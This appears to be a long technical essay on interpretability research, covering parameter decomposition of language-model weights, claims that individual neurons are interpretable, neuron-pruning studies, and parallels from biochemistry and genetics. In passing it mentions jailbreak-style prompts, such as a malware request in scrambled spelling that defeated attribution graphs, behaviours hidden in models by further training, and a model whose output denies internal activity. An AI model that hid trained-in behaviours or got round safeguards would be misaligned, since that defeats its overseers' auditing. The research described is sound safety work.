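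$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}(1,0,0) + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}(0,1,0) + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}(0,0,1)$$

If only the first feature is present, the second and third pieces output zero, and removing either or both changes nothing.

The Delta component, $\Delta$, is what remains of the matrix after subtracting all the pieces, so the pieces and $\Delta$ add up to exactly the matrix. Training keeps $\Delta$ small, and the method always treats it as unnecessary.

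A separate network, the causal-importance function, reads the model's activations and gives every piece a number $g$ between 0 and 1 at each token. A value of 1 means that the piece must stay, and 0 means that removing any part of it should make no difference. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance function so that the masked model's predictions stay close to the original's, as measured by the KL divergence. Some values of $r$ are random. An adversary chooses others, using gradients to search for the masks that do the most damage.

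One penalty pushes importances towards zero, so that few pieces are necessary on any token. But two unrelated mechanisms that are rarely active together could share a piece without increasing this penalty. A frequency penalty discourages such sharing by growing slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is necessary. With importances of 0 or 1, the frequency penalty for a piece necessary on $n$ tokens is $n \log_2(1+n)$, before scaling. The penalty is therefore about 9,970 for one piece necessary on 1,000 tokens, and about 8,970 in total for two pieces necessary on 500 tokens each.

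Going by its published dimensions, the importance function has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the language model it helps to decompose. People can look at examples and describe when a piece matters, but nobody has explained how the function calculates this.

### Pieces that cancel

Suppose a network multiplies every input by a single weight of 3. A bad decomposition could split this weight into pieces of 3, 3 and −3, and say that inputs about sport need only the first piece and inputs about music only the second. The pieces add up to the right weight, and keeping only the "necessary" piece gives the right output. On an input about sport, however, the other two pieces merely cancel:

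| Pieces kept | The input is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| All three | 3 |
| The first | 3 |
| The first and second | 6 |
| The first and third | 0 |

Removing both pieces of the cancelling pair does no harm, but removing only one ruins the output. A method that requires every combination of unnecessary pieces to be removable must therefore count all three pieces as necessary. A single piece of 3 then incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours the correct description.

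Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version of this trick. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, then add one more to make the total match the network's weights. This decomposition would reproduce every training output, but only as a lookup table with no connection to how the network works.

Random masks catch some of these cases, but they mostly test average combinations. When the team trained without an adversary, they could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing.

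### An exact sum and an inexact explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues divided the 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model into 38,912 pieces. The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. About 10,000 pieces were still in use after training, and an average of 205 of them were necessary at each token.

A piece contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix. The 205 pieces for one token therefore contain at most about 790,000 numbers, less than 3% of the weights they come from. Together, all the pieces in use contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the complete list is not clearly shorter than the network. The saving comes from needing only a small part of the list for each token.

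The team measured how well the model predicts text when it runs on the pieces without the Delta components. They also reported the compute recovered, the share of the original training at which the model was equally good:

| What the model runs on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
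| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The first two rows would be identical by definition if the Delta components were included. Leaving them out raises the loss by only about 0.01, so the pieces contain nearly everything in the weights that matters for prediction. This test uses all the pieces, so it is not evidence that a few of them can explain the model.

The residue appears when the unnecessary pieces are removed. Suppose a number inside the network should be 10, and five pieces contribute 9 while 1,000 others contribute 0.001 each. The full sum is exact, but the five pieces alone fall 10% short. Keeping only pieces with an importance above zero raises the loss by 0.23. Random masks raise it less, probably because they leave each unnecessary piece at about half strength on average.

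This method still leaves residue, but of a different kind. The contents of an SAE's error vector are unknown, whereas here the missing effect comes from pieces of the weights that researchers can list and put back. If thousands of these pieces each contribute a little, that supports the critics' first premise, about many weak interactions. But the importance function may instead have wrongly marked a few important pieces as unnecessary, and researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from the loss figures alone.

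The figures in the last two rows are low partly because Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to reward accurate predictions from the important pieces alone during training. They report that doing so could make those predictions almost perfect, but a decomposition can do well on that test without being right, as in the example of 3, 3 and −3. OpenAI's SAE recovered 10% of GPT-4's compute after replacing the activations at one layer, while this method changes every layer. But the models differ too much in size and training to tell from the two percentages which method is better.

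The adversarial test gives the worst results. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens equal probability would score at most 10.8, so removing the wrong combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces makes the model confidently wrong.

We should expect even a good decomposition to fail in this way to some extent. Inactive pieces add small amounts of interference that normally cancel, but an adversary can keep only the pieces whose interference pushes in the same direction. The worst case is then far worse than the typical one, as in the proofs about small transformers. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem by making the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of passages, so that it has to find systematic flaws. They still consider their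 decomposition less robust than it should be, and they do not know how much robustness is enough.

### Against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four feed-forward layers with transcoders. Ordinary transcoders raised the loss more than the weight pieces did for the same number of active components, and this held under three ways of counting them. But the comparison was uneven, because the weight pieces were trained on the model's final predictions and the transcoders on the activations at each layer.

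When the team trained transcoders on the final predictions too, this advantage disappeared. The retrained transcoders did well in the conditions they had trained in and badly elsewhere. Each could read either the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from the transcoders before it:

| Rise in loss | Reading original activations | Reading activations with errors |
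|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on activations with errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| Weight pieces | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders that do well only when their inputs contain one another's errors have probably learned to compensate for those errors, which the original layers never had to do. The weight pieces are more consistent, though their training already included a wide range of partial ablations. The evidence therefore favours the weight pieces for imitating the original calculation, but not for predicting text most accurately with a fixed number of components.

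When the team varied the number of available pieces by a factor of eight, the number in use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly every feature they had. The team also found that 57% of the features in a small transcoder had several close matches in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the weight pieces. This second result is less convincing, because weight pieces from different runs rarely have even one close match.

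Across repeated runs, the average cosine between a piece and its closest match was 0.52 for reading directions and 0.48 for writing directions. Ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81, but transcoders trained on the final predictions reached only 0.44. The number of pieces can therefore be stable even when the pieces themselves differ between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions rather than one correct one.

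The method has a clearer advantage in attention layers, where attribution graphs usually take the attention patterns as given. Researchers can write each attention score as a sum over pairs of pieces, one from each of two weight matrices, just as they can with pairs of SAE features. In the model's second attention layer, these matrices have 15 and 48 pieces in use, which gives 720 pairs. One pair makes several heads attend to recent tokens, a shared behavior that researchers would have split up by studying one head at a time. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced this attention, while removing other pieces from the same matrix had little effect.

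### Six pieces or 150

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 59% after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues needed six pieces to explain this prediction when they required only that the chosen pieces predict "her", but 150 when they also tested random and adversarial masks on the remaining pieces.

The six-piece circuit is easy to follow. Four pieces detect that "princess" is female and carry this information to "lost" through the last attention layer. The other two respond to the verb and favour a pronoun. In the full model, removing just one of the first four changes the most likely word to "his". One of the others is harder to interpret because it responds to both female names and scientific text.

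On its own, the six-piece circuit gives "her" a probability of 90%, compared with 59% for the full model. It also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But adversarial masks on everything outside the circuit reduce the probability to below 0.05%, whereas with the 150-piece circuit it falls only to 44%. The six pieces can produce the answer, but they leave out the parts of the model that raise the probability of other words and the parts that counteract them.

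This is another particularly clear case of an incomplete circuit. A circuit that does better than the model can be missing whatever makes the model uncertain. Bushnaq and colleagues think that many published circuits have the same fault, since researchers rarely test them with adversarial ablation. The 150 pieces may include some that matter only under artificial masks, so the true number could be lower. The team did not try to explain all 150. For "The prince lost his crown", they found 160 pieces, of which 95 also appeared at the same positions in the princess circuit.

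### Changing one piece by hand

If a piece reads one direction and writes another, changing the direction it writes should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a piece that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced its writing direction with the one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked without any training examples and left the model's predictions after other colons largely unchanged.

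The team compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects at the same success rate, both near emoticons and elsewhere. With ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The team had also picked a task for which the model has unusually specialised pieces. The experiment is good evidence that they understood this piece, but weak evidence that most pieces would be as easy to edit.

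### Interactions and larger models

Even a perfect list of pieces would not explain how they interact. Suppose two pieces send 2 and −3 to the same ReLU neuron. Separately they would output 2 and 0, but together they output 0, so their effects don't add up even though the weights add up exactly. The graphs for "her" show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that these interactions are simpler than they might have been.

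They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, and they have to assemble any mechanism that spans several matrices from separate pieces afterwards. Their method of grouping pieces misses connections between different tokens. A reply under their forum post, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, adds that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if they were all active on every token.

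In a post narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the team called the approach more or less ready for models people care about. Shi and colleagues are more cautious and estimate that parameter decomposition works on models of up to about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have published sets of SAEs.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a related method that divides all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 components. The method recovers parts of the circuit for choosing between two names. In one attention head, one component is active on names and another on the tokens after them, and removing both suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. In a later head, components responded more strongly to names when they were repeated, as expected from the earlier account of the circuit. These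 results agree with what researchers already knew about a well-studied task, but the decomposition still does not separate every mechanism into its smallest parts.

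## Whether neurons are already the right parts

Unlike learned directions and pieces of weight matrices, neurons are components that a network already has. They leave no reconstruction error, because a feed-forward layer's output is the sum of what its neurons add. Researchers turned to learned dictionaries largely because so many neurons seemed polysemantic. Cammarata's informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that those researchers misread the evidence, and that people can now understand most neurons in both vision and language models. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped find some of that evidence, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

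### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron, 4e:55 in InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata's team now think it detects V shapes, according to the Chinese technology site Leiphone, which covered his essay in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Pointed fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate it, while round things such as balls and wheels inhibit it.

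The old interpretation relied on feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the adjusted images tended to show whiskers and fur regardless of what the neuron detected. Cammarata's team made the adjusted images activate the network more as real photographs do. They also examined what drives each neuron in the negative direction.

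People can usually find something two objects have in common once they know to look for it, so the flames and the fireboat are better evidence than the V shape itself. A neuron that merely combined a cat detector with a car detector should not respond to the flames or the fireboat.

In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found another classic case, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, which is useful for recognising both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

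Losing two examples weakens the case for superposition but does not refute it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the same network and found curve detectors that were not apparent from single neurons. It also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The extra curve detectors are compatible with Cammarata's view. If one neuron responds most to curves at 0 degrees and another to curves at 45 degrees, a curve at 22 degrees activates both. An SAE can give that combination its own direction, even though neither neuron represented anything unrelated to curves. The split neurons are harder for Cammarata to explain, unless each had one main meaning with several branches.

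### Neurons that branch

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something closely related, and then from there to something else. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Leiphone describes another example, in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli as well.

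Someone who examines the neuron only after training still finds that it responds to both rapeseed and broccoli, which looks much like superposition. Under superposition, a network puts unrelated features on one neuron because they seldom occur at the same time, so knowing some of the neuron's features reveals almost nothing about the others. If neurons branch, a neuron's features should be linked by small steps that researchers can watch during training. Cammarata reports seeing this wherever the team looked, including in the neurons of a retrained InceptionV1 that were hardest to interpret. But a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. A fairer test would measure whether features on the same neuron are more closely related than features picked at random.

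InceptionV1's last layer was once known for having almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. In a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds, but these neurons did not combine unrelated concepts.

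An extreme version of this experiment reduced one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Leiphone reports that all ten neurons were interpretable. One neuron, for curves and rings, did what had previously taken ten separate curve detectors. The layer has no residual stream that would let information bypass these ten neurons.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because superposition works only for rare features. In the smallest case, where two features share the number $h = f_1 - f_2$, the decoder fails only when both are present. If each is present on half of all inputs, that happens a quarter of the time, and the average squared error is

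$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1^2 = 0.25$$

The variance of such a feature is also 0.25, so the decoder does no better than always guessing the average. A network has little to gain from superposing common features. Curves are much more common in photographs than any particular fact is in text, so a language model could superpose rare facts even if InceptionV1 does not superpose curves.

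### Counting neurons with one job

Reported figures for language models have risen sharply. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues gave the median neuron in their small model a score of 0 out of 14. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

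A pole is one end of a neuron's range, so it is a simpler unit than a whole neuron. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent of each other, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons. In a model with a million neurons, and therefore two million poles, the unexplained 2% to 4% would still be 40,000 to 80,000 poles.

Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the chosen thresholds, especially for weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. Whether these responses count as separate functions is partly a subjective judgment. An automated tool also attributed unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the preceding text. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that the next word would be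 "boat".

### Keeping only the strongest activations

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), tested neurons more systematically. It considered three ways neurons could fail as components. Single neurons might rarely have a role of their own, they might respond strongly to too many different things, or it might be impossible to describe them precisely enough to predict their activity.

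The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, whose feed-forward layers consist of many blocks of neurons called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of them. Each neuron multiplies two numbers that it calculates from the incoming vector $x$, then adds a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = a\,w$$

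SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that acts as a gate. It is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. If $g \cdot x$ is 2, the activation is about 5.3 when $u \cdot x$ is 3 and about −5.3 when $u \cdot x$ is −3. If $g \cdot x$ is −5, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of $u \cdot x$ give activations of only about −0.1 and 0.1. A neuron can therefore add or subtract $w$, which is why it has two poles.

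For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later layers came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. If the loss starts at 2.00, it rises to 2.058, and the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives the correct tokens falls by about 6%. If doubling the training compute lowers the loss by about 3%, the pruned model is only as good as one trained with half the compute. The result shows that most weak activations matter little to the average prediction, but it doesn't show what they do on rare inputs.

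### Grouping a neuron's roles

The texts that activate a neuron can look unrelated even when it plays the same role in all of them. Tigges and colleagues therefore traced which earlier components drove each strong activation and which later ones used the result. They grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to describe. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

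Ranking modes by their overall effect is sensible for a summary, but it gives little weight to the cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott. A mode responsible for 0.1% of a neuron's effect could still matter a great deal on the few inputs that trigger it.

Any method that sorts activations into groups may produce neat groups whether or not the network contains them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found regions that predicted social emotions. The paper warns that SAEs, and even causal tests, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A useful control for neurons is a random direction, which mixes many neurons, and Tigges and colleagues included a set of these as baselines.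 There is special reason to think neurons are the right components only if their modes are clearly fewer or simpler than those of such mixtures.

### Predicting activity from a description

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used them to tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
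- It simulated a neuron's strong activations token by token, which recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the most that the test could restore.
- It wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

A description that predicts whether a neuron fires with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it flags if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the prediction is wrong 5% of the time in either direction. Among 1,000 passages, the description would have about a 95% chance of flagging the one where the neuron fires, but it would also flag about 50 others, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would be right. Random text is also an easy test, because a description such as "about ships" would rule out nearly all of it without identifying which ships activate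 the neuron.

The simulation test is harder. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could restore at most 0.008, recovering 73% of that maximum restores 0.0058 and leaves 0.0042 of the increase. The description captures most, but not all, of what the neuron does when it is strongly active. The written texts are good evidence that the descriptions identify what drives a neuron most strongly, but they cannot show whether it also responds to something the description leaves out.

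### What neurons add to the output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the Gospel of John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", although the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs alone. An automatic description of when the neuron is active did not mention the name.

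They read each neuron's output vector with the J-lens (Jacobian lens). Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced this tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions to give one linear map per layer. Applying the map to a vector shows which words the vector favours.

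A few positions with extreme values can distort the average. Suppose the same small change raises the score for "John" by 2, 3 and 1 at three positions, an average of 2. A fourth position with a value of −30 would bring the average down to −6. Anthropic's October 2026 notes describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, calculates a separate map for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results.

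Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This tests superposition more directly than looking at inputs does. If features overlap heavily on neurons, a neuron that is active for one feature should also add parts of others, which the rest of the network must then cancel. This seems rare, at least for concepts the lens can detect.

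A forum user, Viswanath, quotes Gurnee and colleagues as saying that the J-lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Viswanath found that the remaining activity also affects what the model does, even when the model's output denies that anything is there. A neuron could therefore add one concept that the lens can read and others that it can't.

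Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes sense if the layers communicate through a shared residual stream. This consistency would also make neurons easier to catalogue, because researchers would not need a new vocabulary for each layer.

Facts were spread over many neurons, and researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. This partly supports the critics' first premise, because many components contribute, but their contributions can still be interpreted. The network recalls a fact through several paths, much as GPT-2 Small has backups for its name-mover heads.

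### Larger models need more neurons

Tigges and colleagues tested pruning on a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how few neurons each model can keep on each token without its loss rising by more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. The other families of ordinary, or dense, models followed the same pattern:

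| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A fixed limit of 2.9% is slightly stricter for larger models, because their loss is lower and 2.9% of it is a smaller rise. This probably explains some of the increase, though it is hard to see how it could explain a 20-fold one.

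The study also questions the original figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts but left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If researchers instead rank all the active neurons together, they can stay within the same limit by keeping 12%, which is still fairly sparse.

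Expert neurons may look selective partly because of how the router sorts tokens. A neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry will seem to specialise in chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

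If each token needs 286,000 neurons, a complete explanation of even one prediction would be extremely long, however easy each neuron is to interpret. An explanation of a particular behaviour could be much shorter, because many of those neurons may have little to do with it. According to inneratom-ai, researchers at Transluce showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

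### Familiar and unfamiliar text

How readable neurons seem also depends on the text researchers use to study them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that good results on familiar text are not enough, because interpretability is supposed to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour. The post proposes testing neurons on gibberish, tokens that make models malfunction, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests checking whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

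Attribution graphs failed in this way on the request for malware in scrambled spelling, but their error nodes made the failure visible. Descriptions of neurons could also be wrong on such a prompt, but neurons leave no error nodes and nothing else in the calculation would reveal the mistake, so the residue would be harder to notice than an SAE's error.

### Readable neurons and an explained network

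The essay attracted both excitement and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Potts considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda called it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most capable models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. All three commented before the two November studies, whose measurements answer part of Potts's objection.

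They do less to answer Hilton. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles with one main job, and Hilton's 0.01% estimates how much of the network's workings anyone understands, so the two figures are compatible. Someone could know what every neuron detects without knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

Small errors in the descriptions can make a large difference to the total. Suppose 500 neurons each raise an answer's logit by 0.1 and 490 others each lower it by 0.1, for a net effect of 1. Now suppose that every neuron's description is right about the direction of its effect but typically wrong by a quarter about the size. If the errors are independent, their total is typically

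$$0.025 \times \sqrt{990} \approx 0.8$$

which is nearly as large as the net effect. Each description would be useful by itself, but adding them up would barely predict the answer. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and that some readers have taken the essay's claims too far.

Neurons also belong only to the feed-forward layers, while attention heads control which information moves between tokens. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, does not expect one kind of component to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention and another tool for the residual stream. He regards feed-forward layers as already fairly sparse and tractable.

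Neurons can be useful without fully explaining a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they output. These generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered models about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models by further training.

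Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has concentrated more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved and monitoring reasoning that it does not write down.

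## What happened to unexplained residue in biology and physics

Some arguments about whether parts can explain a whole began long before neural networks and have since ended. Biologists have explained some residue by finding more parts, while physicists have explained some by proving that most details of the parts make no difference. We cannot use past cases to estimate how often residue disappears, because people mostly remember the disputes that someone resolved, but we can learn what settled those disputes and how long that took.

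### Fermentation without living cells

In the nineteenth century, Louis Pasteur held that yeast turns sugar into alcohol only as part of the life of whole cells, while the chemist Justus von Liebig thought it was an ordinary chemical breakdown. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand and pressed out the juice. The juice contained no living cells, but it produced alcohol and carbon dioxide when he added sugar. Buchner (1907), in *Cell-Free Fermentation*, placed this work on the boundary between living and lifeless nature. According to Shao (2023), the result was controversial at first but settled the dispute between Pasteur and Liebig.

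Buchner attributed fermentation to a single substance, "zymase", but this explanation turned out to be much too simple. In 1906 Arthur Harden and William Young passed yeast juice through a filter that separated large molecules from small ones. Neither portion fermented sugar alone, but the two together did. By about 1940, biochemists had divided the process into 12 reactions, each with its own enzyme. Bechtel and Richardson use fermentation as a main example in *Discovering Complexity* (1993). They argue that researchers often begin by assigning a whole activity to one part and later find a system of interdependent parts.

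The juice also fermented sugar much more slowly than living yeast did, and someone who thought fermentation required whole cells could have cited that difference as unexplained residue. Part of the difference arose because the juice had too little of an enzyme that breaks down ATP, a molecule that carries energy. Fermentation produces ATP and slows down unless something uses it up, as living cells constantly do. In 1945 Otto Meyerhof added more of the enzyme, and fermentation no longer slowed. The rest of the cell had mattered because it used up ATP, and the added enzyme could do that in its place.

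### A genetic switch

The bacterium *E. coli* makes the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is available, as if the whole cell were adapting to its food. In 1961, François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained this with a few parts, now known as the lac operon. A repressor protein binds to a stretch of DNA called the operator and stops the cell from reading the genes beside it. When lactose is present, a molecule made from it attaches to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA.

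This explains why different kinds of damage have different effects. Bacteria with a broken repressor gene make the enzymes all the time. A working copy of the gene anywhere in the cell restores control, because the repressor protein can move around. Bacteria with a broken operator also make the enzymes all the time, but a working operator on another piece of DNA does not help, because an operator controls only the genes next to it.

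The 1961 explanation of the lac operon left out two weaker operators near the main one. In 1990 Stefan Oehler and colleagues found that removing either one weakened repression only two- or threefold, while removing both weakened it more than 50-fold. The repressor can bind two operators at once by bending the DNA into a loop, and either of the weaker operators can serve as the second. Single ablations failed to reveal GPT-2 Small's backup heads in much the same way. Biologists added the missing parts to their explanation of the lac operon.

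### The missing heritability of height

Genetics offers a case in which researchers have measured the residue for nearly two decades. Narrow-sense heritability is the share of a trait's variance, within a population, that comes from genetic effects that simply add up:

$$h^2 = \frac{\text{variance from additive genetic effects}}{\text{total variance of the trait}}$$

Twin studies put the heritability of height at around 80%. To find the genes responsible, researchers run genome-wide association studies, which test very many common DNA variants one by one for a link with the trait. The first results explained so little of the variance that geneticists began to speak of "missing heritability". *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* and *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* give the figures for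 the earlier studies. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest study.

| Year | People | Variants or regions found | Variance in height explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 (three studies) | More than 50,000 | 54 | About 5% |
| 2010 | More than 180,000 | 180 | About 10% |
| 2018 | About 700,000 | 3,290 | About 24% |
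| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% |

Progress was slow because each variant accounts for so little of the variance. Studies test so many variants that the evidence for each one has to be very strong. A study needs roughly $30/q$ people to have an even chance of detecting a variant that accounts for a share $q$ of the variance. That is 30,000 people for a variant that accounts for 0.1%, and around 900,000 for one that accounts for about 0.0033%, the average in the 2022 study.

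Geneticists could estimate the total long before they could find the individual variants. Two people who are not relatives still share slightly more or less DNA than average by chance. If $A_{ij}$ measures that excess for persons $i$ and $j$, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their heights, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then on average

$$y_i\,y_j = h^2 A_{ij}$$

If pairs with $A_{ij} = 0.01$ have an average product of 0.0045, the heritability is 0.45. In 2010 Yang and colleagues used a method based on this idea and found that common variants together explain about 45% of the variance in height (NHGRI, 2019). Most of the missing heritability was therefore in common variants whose effects were too small to detect one at a time. The 2022 study identified variants that account for nearly all of that share.

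The 45% figure excludes rare variants. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included many of them by using the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Its 40 million variants explain 70.9% of the variance in height, compared with a heritability estimate of 88.2% from relatives in the same database. Across 34 traits, the variants explain an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, but only 34% for telomere length (telomeres are the caps on the ends of chromosomes).

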